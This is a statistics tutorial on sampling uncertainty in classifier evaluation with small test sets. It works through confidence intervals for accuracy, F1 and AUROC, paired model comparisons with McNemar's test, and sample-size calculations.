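# Sampling uncertainty in classifier evaluation with small test sets, and its effect on model selection

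## A test score is an estimate from a sample

A classifier sorts cases into categories, such as benign and malignant tumours. Researchers evaluate it on a finite set of cases whose true categories they know, then report a summary score, such as the share it sorted correctly. The score depends partly on which cases are in the set, so a second set of the same size from the same population would give a somewhat different score. Sampling uncertainty is the amount by which the score would vary across such sets. It matters most when the test set is small, and it causes further problems when researchers use the scores to choose one model out of many.

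Small test sets are common where each case is expensive to collect. In *Classifier uncertainty*, Tötsch and Hoffmann gathered 24 published classifiers from chemistry, biology and medicine, with test sets of 8 to 350 cases. Confidence intervals had been calculated for only one of the 24. When Tötsch and Hoffmann calculated the uncertainty, the plausible range for a basic performance measure was often more than 20 percentage points wide, and sometimes more than 60. They found the papers through an image search, so the collection may not represent any field as a whole.

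### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers output a score for each case. A higher score means the case looks more like the category of interest, by convention called "positive". The score may or may not be a probability. To turn it into a yes or no, the user sets a threshold and treats every case above it as positive.

The choice of threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a common recommendation to consider advanced surgery at a probability of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries put the range of defensible thresholds at 5% to 40%.

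Once there is a threshold, every test case falls into one of four groups: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. A confusion matrix is a table of the four counts, and the common performance measures are all ratios of its entries. One of the classifiers in *Classifier uncertainty* predicts from a quick measurement whether a cocaine sample is of high purity (positive) or low purity (negative). Its developers tested it on 34 samples. It labelled all 26 high-purity samples correctly but mislabelled 2 of the 8 low-purity samples as high.

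| Measure | Meaning | Cocaine test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases that the classifier labels correctly | 32 of 34 (94%) |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of positive cases that it labels positive | 26 of 26 (100%) |
| Specificity | Share of negative cases that it labels negative | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Precision | Share of the cases it labels positive that really are | 26 of 28 (93%) |
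| Prevalence | Share of all cases that are positive | 26 of 34 (76%) |

Accuracy uses all 34 test samples, but specificity uses only 8, so one changed answer among those 8 would move specificity by 12.5 points and accuracy by only about 3. Accuracy also depends on prevalence, so a rule that called every sample high-purity would reach 76% without measuring anything. For this reason, Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calls accuracy inappropriate when one category is much larger than the other.

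### Two curves and the areas under them

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve describes a classifier across all thresholds. It plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) on the horizontal axis. To draw it, analysts rank the test cases by score and lower the threshold one case at a time. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that no case is classified as positive, and ends at the top right, where every case is. Each truly positive case that the threshold passes moves the curve up a step, and each negative case moves it a step to the right. Random scores give a curve near the diagonal, while a good classifier's curve bends toward the top left.

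The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the share of all pairs of one positive and one negative case in which the positive case has the higher score. It equals 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

The precision-recall curve uses the same moving threshold but plots precision against recall. By convention it begins at the top left, with a precision of 1, and it ends where every case counts as positive and precision equals prevalence. In between, precision can fall and rise again. Random scores give a flat line at the height of the prevalence (Xu and Cormode, 2025, *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves*), and the curves of better classifiers bend toward the top right. The area under the curve is the AUPRC. Joining the points with straight lines can overstate performance, so software often reports average precision instead. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning*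 (2026) defines average precision as the mean of the precisions at the rank of each positive case.

A small example shows how prevalence affects AUROC and average precision. Suppose ten cases include three positives, ranked first, third and sixth. Of the 21 positive-negative pairs, 17 are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.81. Precision at the three positives is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, so average precision is 0.72. Now suppose we replace each negative case with ten near-copies that score almost the same, which cuts the prevalence from 30% to about 4%. The classifier separates the two groups as well as before and the AUROC is still 0.81, but average precision drops to 0.42.

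McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, put the difference into a pair of formulas. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen positive case, FPR(t) the false positive rate with the threshold at t, and E the average over such cases. Then:

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − P(negative) × E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

The AUPRC therefore depends on how common negatives are, and it penalises false positives most heavily near the top of the ranking, where few cases lie above the threshold. Many researchers prefer it to the AUROC when positives are rare. McDermott and colleagues argue that rarity alone does not justify this preference, and Van Calster and colleagues see no reason to call the AUROC misleading in such cases.

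### Training, validation and test data

A classifier learns from labelled cases, and its score on those same cases is a poor guide to its performance on new ones, since a flexible model can fit their quirks. Developers therefore divide their data. The training set is for fitting the model. The validation set is for choosing hyperparameters, the settings that someone must fix before the fitting starts, such as the learning rate, the strength of a penalty on complexity or the number of layers in a network. The test set is for scoring the final choice, and it should play no part in either earlier step. A single division of this kind is a holdout. (Medical researchers use "validation" differently: for them it usually means the final evaluation.)

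*Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing as a typical split. With that split, a team with 500 labelled cases would have 100 for validation and 100 for testing.

### One model, many test sets

A classifier might be correct on exactly 85% of the population it will serve. This 85% is its population value. A team cannot observe it directly, but can estimate it by drawing 100 cases at random and counting the correct answers.

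Each case then has an 85% chance of being one that the model gets right, so the number of correct answers behaves like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 85% of the time, and averages 85. If many teams each drew their own 100 cases and scored this same model, their scores would form a sampling distribution. Its standard deviation, called the standard error of the score, is about 3.6 percentage points. Around 95% of the teams would report something between 78% and 92%. About one team in ten would report 90% or more, and about one in ten would report 80% or less. The standard error falls to 1.1 points with 1,000 cases and to roughly 0.4 with 10,000.

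Coin-tossing is an idealisation, but its predictions closely matched the variation that Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues observed when they resampled the data in three classification tasks, one on images and two on text (*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2021). Where errors come in clusters, the true spread of scores is wider than the coin model predicts.

Sensitivity, specificity, AUROC and AUPRC also have sampling distributions, whose spread depends on how many positive and negative cases the test set contains.

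### What the 95% refers to

In practice, a team has one test set and one score. From these it can compute a confidence interval, using a method designed so that a stated share of the intervals from repeated samples, usually 95%, would contain the population value. Some methods use a formula, while others, such as the bootstrap, recompute the metric on many resamples of the test cases. In one brain-scan study, a model had a reported accuracy of 95.0% on 60 test subjects, which is consistent with 57 correct answers. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026) gives the 95% interval for that result as roughly 86.3% to 98.3%, and notes that one more error would have lowered the accuracy to 93.3%.

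The 95% describes how often the method produces an interval that contains the true accuracy. If 1,000 of the teams testing the 85% model each compute an interval, and the method works as intended, about 950 of the intervals will contain 85% and about 50 will not. Any one interval either contains 85% or misses it, and the team that computed it can't tell which. The definition therefore doesn't justify saying that the true accuracy has a 95% chance of lying between the two numbers a team computed.

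Morey and colleagues, in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, distinguish the procedure, which is random, from the interval it has produced, which is fixed. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, statisticians and teachers of methodology, and found that people often misread confidence intervals as probability ranges for the true value. Bayesian credible intervals, which combine the data with a prior assumption about which values are plausible, can be read that way. Tötsch and Hoffmann's credible intervals for the cocaine test ran from 89% to nearly 100% for sensitivity and from 43% to 95% for specificity.

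Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which a method's interval contains the population value. A method designed for 95% coverage may have less because its intervals are too narrow or off-centre, or more because they are needlessly wide. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) want a method to have adequate coverage first and narrow intervals second. Researchers cannot measure coverage from a single test set. They need many samples from a population whose true value they already know, which usually means running a simulation.

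### One trained model, or the recipe behind it

A test score can be used to estimate two different quantities. A hospital about to install a particular model wants to know how well that model will do on its patients, which is fixed-model performance. A researcher proposing a new training method wants to know how well the models it produces tend to do, which is learning-procedure performance. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, call these "risk" and "expected risk", and observe that researchers often propose interval methods without saying which quantity the intervals are meant to cover.

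For a fixed model scored on fresh cases, only the draw of test cases varies. An interval like the one for 57 correct answers out of 60 accounts for this variation, but not for the variation from training the model again.

A learning procedure's score varies with the test cases and the training sample. It can also vary with the hyperparameter search and the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training cases. Bouthillier and colleagues varied these factors separately, with 200 runs for each source of randomness in training, on five tasks that included image classification and language understanding. Resampling the data caused the most variation. The choice of starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and hyperparameter search caused about as much as starting weights on average. Resampling changed both the training cases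 and the test cases, but the good fit of the coin model suggests that the limited size of the test set accounts for most of that effect.

Differences in test accuracy between training runs can come from the choice of test images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, two networks that differ only in their seed can differ by more than one percentage point in test accuracy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports an experiment that tested whether some seeds are really better. Many networks were trained from different seeds, and the 10,000 test images were split into two halves. Gains on one half had almost no correlation with gains on the other. The networks made different mistakes but had nearly the same true accuracy, so retraining until one scored high would have brought almost no real improvement.

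That result is for one kind of network on a fixed training set, and other recipes vary more. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues expect most of the uncertainty to come from the test set for stable methods such as linear regression, but warn that the gap between the two quantities can be substantial for very flexible methods with many input variables, such as random forests. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) describes how to compute an interval for the recipe that covers all the sources of variation. The training data is resampled, a new system is trained with a new seed on each resample, and the test cases are resampled when each system is scored. Few teams have the computing power to do this many times for a large model. Cross-validation, which trains on most of the data and tests on the rest in rotation, uses several training sets with less computation, though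 it is not always clear which of the two questions it answers.

### Errors that more cases do not fix

All of this assumes that the labels are right and that the test cases are independent random draws from the population of interest. Lytsy and colleagues include this condition when they explain coverage, saying that it holds "in the absence of bias".

If human annotators mislabel 5% of the test cases, a perfect classifier will score about 95%. Even a test set of a million cases would make that figure more precise without correcting it. Anglin notes that experts can reasonably disagree, and that language models are now good enough that when a model and a human disagree, it can be unclear which is wrong. Some researchers therefore prefer to report agreement between human and machine without treating either as the truth.

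The test set may also differ from the population in which people will use the model. When a disease is rare, medical researchers often include extra positive cases to get enough patients who have it. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a precision of 90% when half the cases are positive, but about 8% when one case in a hundred is. An interval computed from the balanced test set would not reflect this drop. Tötsch and Hoffmann did not know whether the 34 cocaine samples had the same mix of purities as the samples in criminal cases, so they declined to estimate how often the method would lead to a wrongful charge. Sensitivity and specificity can also change between hospitals, scanners or years. Van Calster and colleagues therefore distinguish internal validation, on data from the population that supplied the training cases, from external validation, on data from another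 place, time or setting.

Test cases are not independent when they share a source. Ten messages from one author, or ten scans from one patient, carry less information than ten from different people, so a calculation that treats them as ten independent draws gives an interval that is too narrow.

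## Formulas for accuracy and for the gap between two models

When test cases are independent draws from the population, the standard error of an accuracy can be derived from the variance of the score on a single case. Each case scores 1 if the model labels it correctly and 0 if it does not. The observed accuracy p̂ is the average of these scores, and the true accuracy p is the probability that a case scores 1. The variance of a single score is its average squared distance from p. This squared distance is (1 − p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1 − p, so the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

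Variances of independent quantities add, so the number of correct answers among n cases has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n turns it into an accuracy and divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For the model with 85% true accuracy and 100 test cases, this gives the 3.6 points quoted earlier. With 100 cases, the standard error is largest for a model that is right half the time (5 points) and shrinks as accuracy approaches 0% or 100% (2.2 points at 95%). Because n is under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

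### Four intervals for one score

A team doesn't know p, so the textbook method puts the observed accuracy in its place. A normal (bell-shaped) distribution has 95% of its mass within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, which gives the Wald interval:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

For 90 correct answers out of 100 the estimated standard error is 3 points, and the interval runs from 84.1% to 95.9%.

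The formula fails when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 50 out of 50 right, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval has no width, even though 50 cases can't prove the model perfect. With 100 cases, a score of 97, 98 or 99 puts the upper end of the interval above 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports both faults in intervals for language models on a 20-question tool-use benchmark.

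The Wald interval is too narrow when a lucky sample inflates the score. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 95% and many teams each test it on 50 cases. About 8% of them will see a perfect score, and their zero-width intervals will all miss the true value, so coverage cannot exceed 92% even before counting other misses. Coverage can also be too low for accuracies away from 0% and 100%, because the interval uses a smooth bell curve to approximate a whole-number count of correct answers. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that with 100 cases the coverage is 95.2% when the true proportion is 0.106 and 91.1% when it is 0.107.

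The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids plugging in p̂. It contains every value of p for which the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from that p. Solving the resulting quadratic equation for x correct answers, with z = 1.96, gives:

(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z√n / (n + z²) × √( p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n) )

For 90 correct out of 100, the interval is 82.6% to 94.5%. It extends further below 90% than above it because the standard error is 3.8 points for a model with a true accuracy of 82.6%, but 2.3 points for one at 94.5%.

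The Agresti–Coull interval, a simpler alternative to the Wilson interval, adds z²/2 (about two) imaginary correct answers and the same number of wrong ones to the data, then applies the Wald formula to the enlarged sample. It has the same centre as the Wilson interval and is never shorter.

Clopper and Pearson calculated their interval from exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. The lower limit is the accuracy at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of scoring as well as it did or better, and the upper limit is the accuracy at which it would have a 2.5% chance of scoring as badly or worse. This method guarantees coverage of at least 95%, but the interval is usually wider than it needs to be.

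The table compares the four methods on three results. The middle result is the specificity of the cocaine test, which labelled 6 of 8 low-purity samples correctly.

| Correct | Wald | Wilson | Agresti–Coull | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 84.1% to 95.9% | 82.6% to 94.5% | 82.4% to 94.7% | 82.4% to 95.1% |
| 6 of 8 | 45.0% to 105.0% | 40.9% to 92.9% | 40.1% to 93.7% | 34.9% to 96.8% |
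| 50 of 50 | 100% to 100% | 92.9% to 100% | 91.5% to 101.4% | 92.9% to 100% |

Software normally cuts off limits above 100%. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that behaves similarly for 40 cases or fewer, and the Agresti–Coull interval for larger samples because it is easy to remember. They call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative", but it remains the natural choice for anyone who must guarantee at least 95% coverage. Bowyer and colleagues also prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and point out that both take a line or two of code.

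If a model makes no errors on n test cases, the rule of three puts its error rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A model with error rate e gets all n cases right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives almost exactly 3/n when n is above 30 or so. After 50 correct answers out of 50, the rule puts the error rate below 6% and the accuracy above 94%. The Clopper–Pearson lower limit on accuracy is 92.9%, which is lower because that method allows 2.5% at each end of the interval, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at one end.

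### Sensitivity, precision and F1

The same intervals apply to sensitivity, specificity and precision, with each measure's own denominator as n. Suppose a test set has 500 cases, of which 50 are positive. A classifier finds 40 of the positives and also labels 20 negatives as positive.

| Measure | Count | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 470 of 500 | 94.0% | 1.1 points |
| Specificity | 430 of 450 | 95.6% | 1.0 points |
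| Sensitivity | 40 of 50 | 80.0% | 5.7 points |
| Precision | 40 of 60 | 66.7% | 6.1 points |

Sensitivity and precision are five to six times as uncertain as accuracy here, although all four numbers come from the same 500 cases. Adding negative cases would make accuracy look less uncertain but would not reduce the uncertainty in sensitivity.

Precision is also harder to plan for, because a team can decide in advance how many positive cases to collect but not how many cases the classifier will label positive. That number varies with the sample, so another 500 cases might produce 52 such labels, or 69. After the test, the team can use the count as n in the ordinary intervals, but beforehand it can only guess how wide they will be. At a very strict threshold the classifier may label only a handful of cases positive, and then a single false alarm can move precision by ten points or more. For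 this reason, Urlus, Baak and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise sampling uncertainties on the Precision-Recall curve*, found the uncertainty largest at the low-recall end of the curve. They also showed that errors in precision and recall are positively correlated, since one more true positive raises both. In the example above the correlation is about 0.26.

The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean. In terms of counts it is

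F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP, FP and FN are the true positives, false positives and false negatives. The example gives 80/110, or 72.7%. F1 is not an average of scores for individual cases, and its denominator changes from sample to sample, so the formula for the standard error of a proportion does not apply directly. The report on Meta's Llama 3 models gave no intervals for measures of this sort, as Bowyer and colleagues note.

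There is a way round the problem. Leave out the true negatives, which F1 ignores, and call the number of remaining cases m. The share of these that are true positives, F* = TP/m, is an ordinary proportion, and F1 equals 2F*/(1 + F*). A small change in F* therefore changes F1 by 2/(1 + F*)² times as much, and the standard error stretches by the same factor. Statisticians call this the delta method. *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (2023) gives the result as

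SE(F1) = √( F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1)² / (2m) )

With m = 70 in the example, the standard error is 4.8 points and the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 82%. Like the Wald interval, it assumes a bell curve and becomes unreliable when m is small. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian alternative, which draws thousands of plausible sets of probabilities for the four cells of the confusion matrix, computes F1 for each, and reports the middle 95% of the values.

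### The gap between two models

Suppose models A and B label the same 500 test cases, and A gets 430 right (86%) while B gets 425 right (85%). If the two models had been tested on separate samples, the variances of their scores would add, and the standard error of the gap would be √(0.86 × 0.14/500 + 0.85 × 0.15/500), or 2.2 points. That figure is too large for a paired comparison. Many of the same cases are easy or hard for both models, so an unusually easy test set raises both scores and changes the gap little.

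To measure the gap properly we need to know how the models' answers line up:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 405 | 25 |
| **A wrong** | 20 | 50 |

Score each case +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if they are both right or both wrong. Let b be the number of cases that only A gets right (25) and c the number that only B gets right (20). The average score is (b − c)/n, which is the gap in accuracy. The average squared score is (b + c)/n, since +1 and −1 both square to 1. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so dividing by n and taking the root gives

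SE(gap) = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

For these numbers, the paired standard error is √44.95/500, or 1.3 points, which is 40% smaller than the unpaired standard error for the same test cases. The 1-point gap has a 95% interval from about −1.6 to +3.6 points, so the data still do not show which model is better.

The cases on which the models agree hardly matter. When the gap is small, the formula gives approximately √(d/n), where d is the disagreement rate, (b + c)/n. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) therefore treats b + c as the effective sample size of a paired comparison, which here would be 45 instead of 500. In its audit of systems that answer questions about long videos, a 3.0-point gain from giving the model extra evidence was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from choosing different video frames, because adding evidence changed fewer answers on the same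 number of questions.

A team can compute b and c only if it has kept each model's result on every case. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) compared language models with compressed versions of themselves on 500 items per benchmark. The per-item records were not kept, so the paper could report an interval for the original model's accuracy but not for the gap. Readers of a paper that prints only two accuracies cannot compute b and c either.

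### McNemar's test

In 1947 Quinn McNemar turned the same counts into a significance test. If the two models are equally accurate, a case on which they disagree is as likely to favour A as B, so b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and the test declares a difference, at the 5% level, when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. In the example z is 5/√45, or 0.75. Two equally accurate models would produce a gap at least this large about 46% of the time. This percentage is the p-value, and a value below 5% is the usual standard for calling a result significant. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends McNemar's test over the older method of comparing two proportions as if they came from separate samples, following a 1998 study by Thomas Dietterich.

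Different versions of the test can give different results. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example with b = 7 and c = 1. The formula above, which relies on the bell curve, gives a p-value of 0.034. The exact coin-toss probabilities give 0.070. A compromise called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, gives 0.039.

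Fagerland and colleagues advise against the exact version for small samples, though textbooks often recommend it. They computed error rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. The exact test's false alarm rate never exceeded 3.7%, below the 5% allowed, and this caution makes it miss real differences. The bell-curve version slightly exceeded 5%, reaching 5.4% at worst. The mid-p version stayed below 5% throughout and was nearly as good at finding real differences.

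The choice between the bell-curve and exact versions of the test can matter even with a large test set. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared two language models on 10,042 questions and found a gap of 0.46 points, with a p-value of 0.049 from the bell-curve version and 0.054 from the exact one. It would be unwise to base a conclusion on which side of 0.05 such a result falls.

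### How many cases a gap requires

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. A common target is 80%. To be significant at the 5% level, the observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would fall short in half of all samples. For it to clear the bar in 80% of samples, the true gap must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, or 2.80 in all. Putting in the standard error of a paired gap and solving for n gives

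n = 2.80² × (d − g²) / g²

where g is the true gap and d the disagreement rate, both as fractions. At the 9% disagreement of our example, detecting a 1-point gap takes 7.85 × 0.0899/0.0001, or about 7,000 cases. With 500 cases the smallest gap that the test would detect 80% of the time is about 3.8 points.

The formula performed well on real data. Kotawala took three pairs of language models with gaps of 6 to 10 points, computed the required n for each, and drew 1,000 samples of that size from the models' actual results. McNemar's test detected the gap in 80% to 83% of the samples. Across 40 pairs of models, a formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many cases as the paired formula. Several popular calculators handle only separate samples, and Kotawala warns against correcting their output by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the models' scores. This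 gives about half the number of cases needed, because the calculators' figures account for variation in only one of the two scores.

A test with low power also tends to exaggerate the gaps it finds significant. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) simulated a test set of 500 items and two models that disagreed on 10% of them, with a true gap of 2 points. The power was only about 25%. The standard error is 1.4 points, so an observed gap has to reach about 2.8 points to be significant, and every significant result in favour of the better model overstates the true gap. On average, the significant gaps were 1.9 times the true size. With 2,000 items, the power rose to nearly 80% and the exaggeration fell to a factor of 1.1.

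To use the formula, a team needs to estimate d before it collects the test set, and the validation set is a good source for that estimate. Among models submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Card and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between agreement rates on validation data and on test data.

Published disagreement rates are another guide. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between language models and their compressed versions. The median disagreement was 12%, but it was 14% on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. At those rates, detecting a 1-point gap takes about 11,000 cases on MMLU and about 3,800 on GPQA. GPQA needs fewer because the two versions are more often both right or both wrong.

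Finding no significant difference between two models does not show that they are the same, and may only mean that the test set was too small. In 145 of Singh's comparisons the two versions had exactly the same accuracy, yet in 128 of those they got different questions right. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark with 322 test items, could detect differences of 3.6 points among its top five systems at a strict 1% level, but the largest gap between any two of them was 2.8 points. To show that two models are equivalent, one has to choose a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and then show that the interval for the gap lies entirely inside it. The 500-case example above would fail at that margin.

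### Overlapping intervals

Readers often compare two models by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. If the intervals do not overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level, but it can also be significant when they do. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on household health surveys, warns against treating overlap as evidence that a difference is not significant.

Checking whether two models' 95% confidence intervals overlap is a far stricter test than testing the gap between their scores at the 5% level. Suppose the two scores come from separate samples and have the same standard error, s. Each interval extends 1.96s from its centre, so the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.92s. The standard error of the gap is √2 × s, so a gap of 2.77s is already significant. In the simulations of *Contrasting Diversity Values*, overlap gave roughly the same result as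 a 5% test only when the intervals were drawn at the 84% level.

Checking whether the intervals overlap is even less reliable on a shared test set, because separate intervals ignore the pairing. Suppose that A alone is right on 25 of the 500 cases, as before, but B alone is right on just 8. A now scores 86.0%, with a Wilson interval of 82.7% to 88.8%, and B scores 82.6%, with an interval of 79.0% to 85.7%. The intervals overlap by 3 points, yet McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.003.

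### When cases are not independent

Every formula in this section relies on adding the variances of separate cases, which is valid only when the cases are independent draws. If several scans come from one patient, a model's errors on them tend to be correlated, and the variance of the total number of errors also includes a covariance term for every pair of scans from the same patient.

When the groups are of similar size, the variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

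1 + (k − 1) × r

Here k is the number of cases in each group and r is the correlation between cases in the same group. With 500 scans from 50 patients and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the test set gives about as much precision as 180 independent scans. For a paired comparison, r is the correlation between the +1, 0 and −1 scores, so grouping adds little uncertainty if it affects both models equally.

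Even a tiny correlation matters when the groups are large. Kotawala applied the correction to the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart, and the correlation within subjects was only 0.036. But with more than 800 questions per subject on average, the correction still raised the required number of cases from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. The correction treats the 14 subjects as a sample from a wider range of subjects. It requires far too many cases if the question is only which model does better on those same 14 subjects in the same proportions, because only the questions would change in a new sample.

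## Formulas for AUROC, and why AUPRC is harder

AUROC is an average over pairs of test cases, and these pairs are not independent even when the cases are, because some pairs share a case.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, describe a radiologist who rated CT images of 109 patients on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Of these patients, 51 had disease and 58 did not, giving 51 × 58 = 2,958 pairs of one abnormal and one normal image. A pair scores 1 if the abnormal image has the higher rating, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. The average score, 0.893, is the AUROC. It is also the Wilcoxon or Mann-Whitney statistic, whose sampling behaviour statisticians already understood.

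If the 2,958 pairs were independent, the formula for accuracy would give a standard error of √(0.893 × 0.107 / 2,958), or 0.006. The correct standard error is about 0.032, more than five times as large. Each abnormal image appears in 58 pairs, so if the radiologist misses one, dozens of pairs are ranked incorrectly. Hanley and McNeil calculated that about 100 separate pairs, with no image used twice, would give a similar standard error.

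### The Hanley–McNeil standard error

The formula adds up the variance of every pair and the covariance of every two pairs that share a case. With a true AUROC of θ, n₁ positives and n₀ negatives, it is

SE = √( [ θ(1 − θ) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²) ] / (n₁n₀) )

The term θ(1 − θ) is the variance of a single pair, just as p(1 − p) is the variance of a single answer. Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both score above the same random negative. If those two comparisons were independent, Q₁ would equal θ², so Q₁ − θ² is the covariance of two pairs that share a negative. Each pair shares its negative with n₁ − 1 other pairs. Q₂ is the probability that one random positive scores above two random negatives, and Q₂ − θ² is the covariance of two pairs that share a positive. Each pair shares its positive with n₀ − 1 other pairs. Pairs with no case in common have zero covariance.

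An analyst can estimate Q₁ and Q₂ by counting in the test data. To plan a study before any data exist, Hanley and McNeil offered a shortcut that assumes exponential score distributions:

Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ)  and  Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ)

They compared the exponential distribution with normal and gamma distributions and found that the standard error hardly changed, though the exponential gave slightly larger, more cautious estimates for AUROCs of 0.8 or more.

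For an AUROC of 0.85, Q₁ is 0.739, Q₂ is 0.781 and θ² is 0.7225. With 20 positives and 180 negatives, the sum in square brackets is 0.13 + 0.32 + 10.49 = 10.93. Dividing by the 3,600 pairs and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.055. With 100 of each, the sum is 7.57 and there are 10,000 pairs, so the standard error is 0.028. Both test sets have 200 cases, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.96 for the unbalanced one and from 0.80 to 0.90 for the balanced one.

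### The rarer class sets the precision

In the unbalanced test set, 96% of the sum comes from the last term, which reflects how much one sample of 20 positives can differ from another. Adding negatives gives a more precise estimate of each positive's place in the ranking, but it doesn't reduce the variation between samples of positives. Raising the negatives from 180 to 1,980 makes the test set ten times as large but lowers the standard error only from 0.055 to 0.054.

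The exponential shortcut somewhat overstates how much having few positives increases the standard error, because it assumes that the scores of positives are more spread out than those of negatives. If both classes' scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the standard error for 20 positives and 180 negatives is 0.044. Newcombe's 2006 variant treats the classes symmetrically by replacing n₁ and n₀ in the square brackets with their average, and gives 0.046.

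Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, use a much simpler rule, in which the standard error is at most about 1/(2√N), where N is the size of the smaller class. The table compares it with the two longer formulas at an AUROC of 0.85.

| Positives | Negatives | Hanley–McNeil | Newcombe | 1/(2√N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 0.055 | 0.046 | 0.112 |
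| 20 | 1,980 | 0.054 | 0.044 | 0.112 |
| 40 | 360 | 0.039 | 0.032 | 0.079 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.050 |
| 150 | 1,350 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.041 |

The simple rule is about twice as large as the Hanley–McNeil value here. Pollet and McDermott call it a heuristic, but for scores without ties it is a true upper limit. Van Dantzig proved in 1951 that Q₁ − θ² and Q₂ − θ² sum to at most θ(1 − θ). Using the size of the larger class in both places in the formula then gives a variance of at most θ(1 − θ)/N. This limit is largest at an AUROC of 0.5, where it equals 1/(4N). Keeping θ gives a tighter limit, which is 0.080 for the first row of the table.

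Pollet and McDermott used the rule to choose prediction tasks when they compared 12 algorithms on hospital records. They required at least 150 cases in the smaller class for automatically generated tasks, but only 40 for tasks that clinicians would recognise as meaningful, because these often had smaller cohorts. One of the clinically meaningful tasks, predicting circulatory failure, had 45 positives. The five best algorithms on it scored between 0.878 and 0.901, a range narrower than the standard error of each score, which is about 0.03 by the Hanley–McNeil formula. They based their conclusions on averages over ten tasks in each group.

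### DeLong's method

DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, estimate the standard error from the scores themselves, without assuming a shape for their distribution. Stata's *roctab* command uses this method by default and offers Hanley and McNeil's as an option. For a single model the calculation has four steps:

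1. For each positive case, find the share of negatives that score below it, counting ties as half.
2. For each negative case, find the share of positives that score above it.
3. Compute the sample variance of each of the two lists.
4. Divide each variance by the number of cases in its list, add the two results and take the square root.

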